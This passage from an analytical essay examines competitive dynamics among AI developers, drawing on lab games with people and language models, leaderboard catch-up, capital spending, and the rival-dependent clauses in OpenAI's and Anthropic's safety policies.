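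The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After their own Unsafe choice, players who were further behind were less likely to choose Unsafe. The effect of position is hard to interpret because Unsafe choices move a player forward, so the players in front include many who were inclined to choose Unsafe anyway.

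The game also leaves out shared danger, since a setback hurts only the winner. In most of the models above, a disaster harms both developers, which gives each a reason to want the other to slow down. People might respond quite differently to a rival whose recklessness could ruin them too, or if more than a few pounds were at stake.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from five facts: its own last choice, the rival's last choice, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. The last column of the table shows how much of the prediction came from the rival's last choice.

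| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |

The other three models, all versions of Google's Gemini, chose Unsafe between 73 and 83 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but its rival's behaviour hardly helped to predict its own. Claude Sonnet 5 was far more cautious than people, though its choices depended on its rival's about as much as theirs did. How often a player chooses Unsafe is therefore a poor predictor of how strongly it responds to its rival.

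The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because it counts some of the effect of risk as a response to the rival. Claude Opus 5 and the copy it played against both chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The rival's last move therefore depended closely on the risk level, and the two players' moves could have matched even if neither had responded to the other.

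Theory did no better at predicting people's choices. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary version of the game, in which successful strategies spread by imitation. Pham and colleagues calculate that, at this model's main settings, Unsafe play should be 99 percent at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest. People played Unsafe 64 percent of the time at the lowest risk and 56 percent at the other two levels. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the human data better only by assuming that payoffs influence imitation much less and that players try strategies at random more often.

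Instructions had a very large effect on how the language models played. When Pham and colleagues told a model to act as an executive with the highest of six levels of risk tolerance instead of the lowest, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk tolerance made almost no difference to how they played. Anyone who simulates an AI race with language models could therefore get very different results by changing the model or a sentence of the prompt.

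It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of only one small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. The seven models in the main comparison, which did not include this one, may have understood the game much better.

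### What catch-up on a leaderboard measures

Companies leave more public evidence about their models than about their decisions. Raman and colleagues used LM Arena ratings to test whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. They studied 12 developers and eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each new release, they compared the improvement in a category with the developer's previous gap to its best rival in that category. Each additional 10 points of gap was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement. Given the uncertainty they report, the true figure is probably between about 2.5 and 7 points.

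This estimate is in rating points, while a reaction curve in spending is in dollars. It therefore doesn't show that developers' spending has a responsiveness of 0.48, which would put two developers well inside the stable range. A developer might gain 5 points by hiring one good team, copying a published method or spending a billion dollars more on computing. The estimate would be the same in each case.

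A deeper problem is that the gap depends on A's own score as well as the leader's. Suppose the leader scores 1,450 in coding and A scores 1,400. The gap would be 60 points instead of 50 if the leader had improved by 10 points, or if A's last model had scored 10 points lower. Only the first case involves a change by the rival, and a reaction curve describes how a developer responds to such a change.

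Raman and colleagues' method mostly detects whether developers improve where their own scores are weak, rather than where their rivals are unusually strong. To remove trends that affect everyone, it gives each category its own baseline in each quarter. At any one time, the leader's score in a category is the same for every developer chasing it, so the baseline absorbs most of its effect. What remains is largely a comparison between developers with strong and weak scores. The paper's further analysis supports this reading, because improvement is associated more with a developer's own weakness than with unusual strength in its rivals.

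A developer with no competitors might behave the same way. If it had neglected mathematics, the easiest improvements would probably be there. Chance could also contribute, because a model that scores badly through bad luck will usually be followed by one that scores better. But Raman and colleagues' checks suggest that measurement noise can't explain the whole pattern.

It is also unclear why the gap between the leading and tenth-ranked models has roughly halved since July 2024. Catch-up theory would predict this if followers close a steady fraction of their gap. The gap could be narrowing because the leader's progress alarms followers, because good methods spread quickly, or because users find it harder to tell two excellent models apart. Raman and colleagues make no causal claim, and point out that competition and model development influence each other continuously.

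### Spending that rises together

Capital spending is closer to the choice that firms make in the reaction-curve models. According to Wachter and Wachter, forecasters expected the five biggest American technology firms to roughly double their capital spending in 2026. Firms can raise their budgets together without responding to one another, even though it looks as if they are.

Suppose A and B each spend $50 billion one year and $100 billion the next. One explanation is that each spends what its own customers justify, regardless of its rival's budget, and demand has doubled. Another is that each spends a base amount plus 0.6 times its rival's budget, and growing demand has raised the base from $20 billion to $40 billion. This moves the equilibrium from $50 billion each to $100 billion each.

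| | Each spends before | Each spends after | True responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response to the rival | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Strong response to the rival | 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50 | 40 + 0.6 × 100 = 100 | 0.6 |

In both cases, A adds a dollar for every dollar B adds, so an observer who compared the two budgets might wrongly conclude that responsiveness was 1 and that the pair were on the edge of escalation. Economists call this an identification problem, because the data fit several explanations and do not show which is right. Cheaper chips, easier credit and growing demand all reach competing developers at about the same time, just as the risk level reached both copies of Claude Opus 5.

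The order in which companies announce investments does not show whether one is responding to the other. If B announces a data centre in March and A announces one in June, A may be responding to B, or it may have seen the same sales figures three months later. Companies also plan data centres years ahead and try to anticipate their rivals, so A may respond to B's move before B makes it. Some of the biggest spenders rent computing to AI developers, so their budgets may depend more on their customers' orders than on their competitors' plans.

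An event that changes one developer's reasons for spending but not the other's would help measure how strongly the other responds. Suppose an event makes B want to spend 10 more at every level of A's spending. If neither responds to the other, B's spending rises by 10 and A's stays the same. If both have a responsiveness of 0.6, B's rises by 15.6 and A's by 9.4. Dividing A's increase by B's gives A's responsiveness, 0.6.

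Real events rarely give researchers such clean evidence. In the spring of 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported that Anthropic had reached its year-end revenue target of $30 billion a year eight months early, while OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users. Researchers need cases like this, where demand surprises two rivals in opposite directions, but these two surprises may have been linked. Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses, and may have taken some of those sales from OpenAI.

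According to the same report, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. This looks like the delayed restraint described earlier, since its bills seem to have put pressure on the company only after it had committed to the contracts.

### When a launch enlarges the market

How much a developer should respond to a rival also depends on what it loses when that rival advances. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tracked the mobile apps of seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and compared daily users in the 30 days before and after each of 15 major launches. The total rose every time, by 13.7 percent on average. The launching company's rivals often gained users too. ChatGPT's user base grew when Anthropic launched Claude 3.5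 Sonnet, and Claude's grew when OpenAI launched o3.

These figures don't show that the launches caused the growth. The market roughly tripled during the study, so most 30-day periods would have shown an increase even without a launch. Some launches were also close enough together for the same growth to be counted twice. The total rose by 19 percent around the release of o3 in April 2025, but ChatGPT had been adding up to 5 million daily users a day in late March, and the comparison may include part of that surge. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe the result as a correlation.

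A journal version, *Three Winning AI Strategies*, concludes more cautiously that launches benefit the company that makes them without measurable harm to rivals. Harm may be hard to measure in a market growing this fast. When users moved to Claude in early 2026 in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, Daniel McCarthy, one of the researchers, told the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business that OpenAI's active users stayed basically flat, which he took as a sign that the whole market had expanded. But OpenAI's user numbers had been climbing quickly, so the lack of growth could reflect a substantial loss.

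If launches do enlarge the market, the lottery contest from earlier needs a prize that grows. Suppose the market is worth *kSᵉ*, where *S* is the two developers' combined computing and *e* is between 0 and 1, so that each increase in computing adds less than the last. At the tie, the slope of each developer's reaction curve is then

−e / (2 + e).

With a fixed prize, *e* and the slope are both zero. If *e* is 0.5, quadrupling the combined computing doubles the market, and the slope is −0.2. A developer then cuts its computing by about 0.2 units for each unit its rival adds, because the rival has already won the customers who were easiest to attract. Yet each developer spends 37.5 percent of the market's value on computing, compared with 25 percent when the prize is fixed, because its spending also creates new business. So in a growing market, developers can have much higher budgets but respond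 less to a rival's increase, or even cut back.

In the contest, developers also spend more when customers favor the best model more strongly, and if customers favor it strongly enough, the equilibrium disappears. Raman and colleagues looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers in use, a count that gives more weight to those with large shares, grew by a factor of 2.7. This is some evidence that customers don't all switch to whichever model is slightly ahead. But the models had also become more alike in quality, which would spread out demand even if customers favored the best model fairly strongly.

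Cohen and colleagues' data cover consumer apps but not contracts with companies or sales to software developers, where Anthropic has been strongest. When a company signs an exclusive contract with one AI developer, the other loses a potential customer, so competition there may be much closer to a fight over a fixed prize.

### Release dates and pauses

From late 2025 to April 2026, the lead in AI seemed to pass from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic, before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 again ranked among the top models. Axios described an industry whose leader changes every few months. The lead could change this often even if developers took no notice of their rivals. For example, if two developers each release a model every six months, three months apart, and every new model is better than all the earlier ones, the lead changes every three months.

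Release dates also move for legal reasons. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. It found 68 cases in which a model reached the European Union or the United Kingdom later than the United States, or not at all. It tentatively attributed 56 of these to regulation, particularly data protection law. Nine had other main causes, such as limited computing capacity or a product that was not ready.

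Such delays might help with the identification problem because they affected some companies more than others. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, compared with 11 percent for the four companies together. A researcher could check whether Meta's rivals took longer to release their models in Europe when Meta was absent. However, this would only show how companies respond to a rival in regional launches, which may have little influence on how fast a company trains its next model.

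The earlier training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic both followed security problems, so a shared danger explains them at least as well as one company responding to the other. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found that its unreleased model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

A decision by Anthropic at the end of November is more informative. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks and could be extended. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the decision was a precaution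 and that no incident had prompted it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with a racing rival gains nothing by slowing down alone. Anthropic may have thought that it was ahead, that the danger was high, that others would follow, or that a six-week delay would do it little harm. It was also moving dozens of staff to security and monitoring, so part of the delay went to extra safety work, which the model leaves out.

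Anthropic announced the delay publicly, so its rivals learned of it at once. If they also slow down in early 2027, that will be some evidence that one developer's restraint encourages restraint in others. It won't be conclusive, because Anthropic delayed to protect its models from theft and to raise its standards for alignment, and its rivals have the same reasons to slow down.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

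Companies also say directly that their conduct depends on their competitors. For example, in an exchange in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause if everyone joined it. Semafor reported that the two had suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Written policies are better evidence than conference remarks because they give conditions that outsiders can check.

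In April 2025, OpenAI added such a condition to its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

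The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose A and B both follow this rule and start at 8 on a safeguard scale from 0 to 10. If A breaks the rule and releases a system at 5, B may come down to just above 5. A can't then use the rule to go lower, because B is still the more careful of the two. Responses stop after one step and the result is stable, but the less careful developer has pulled the other down almost to its own level.

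Whether the condition about overall risk allows the adjustment also depends on how much danger a second dangerous release is assumed to add. If a rival's release has already created most of the danger, a second may seem to add little. This is the case in which one fast developer causes the whole harm and restraint by the other brings no safety. If two dangerous systems are much worse than one, the condition would forbid the adjustment.

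This framework may not last much longer. In August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because models were reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework, linking to the April 2025 announcement, to classify Astra as the company's first model with critical hacking ability.

Anthropic's policy changed more. In February 2026 the company dropped a commitment to pause that had applied regardless of what other developers did. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is unusually direct evidence of a response to rivals, although a company may prefer to blame competitors for a decision that also benefits it financially.

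Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore has two levels. Anthropic plans to meet the lower one regardless of what its rivals do. The higher one is a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic commits to following only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

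This is how a player in a stag hunt would behave, except that Anthropic also commits to a minimum standard. Anthropic has promised that if a rival adopts the higher standard and can prove it, Anthropic will soon do the same. That should make it easier for a developer to go first. But if every developer adopted this policy and waited for the others, they would all stay at the lower standard without breaking their promises.

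According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the February policy also no longer requires a pause if Anthropic believes that it does not lead its competitors. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which a firm that is behind always races, except that their firms know who is ahead. When the top models are separated by a few points and the lead changes every few months, every developer can honestly believe that it is not the leader, so none would have to pause under such a policy.

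Such a rule may also make a company more eager to lead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, which includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If two developers each believe that only the leader has room to be careful, both will race to lead. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying the release of a model called Mythos.

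The new policy requires regular risk reports that cover both the overall danger and the part that Anthropic's own models add. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company could use these reports to say that the industry's overall risk was unacceptably high while continuing to develop its own models. Anthropic would then resemble the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model that keep racing even though they expect to lose from it.

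Both companies slowed down in 2026 for their own reasons, so the clauses about rivals in their policies don't explain the pauses. Either these companies are more willing to slow down alone than their policies require, or short delays set them back so little that a rival's behaviour hardly matters.

A longer period of restraint would probably test the conditions for a stable equilibrium properly. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for pacing, which Anthropic's policy already promises if others join in. To keep that promise, Anthropic needs good reason to believe that its competitors are holding back. The simplest way to find out would be to discuss plans with them, but that could come close to the kind of agreement that antitrust law forbids.
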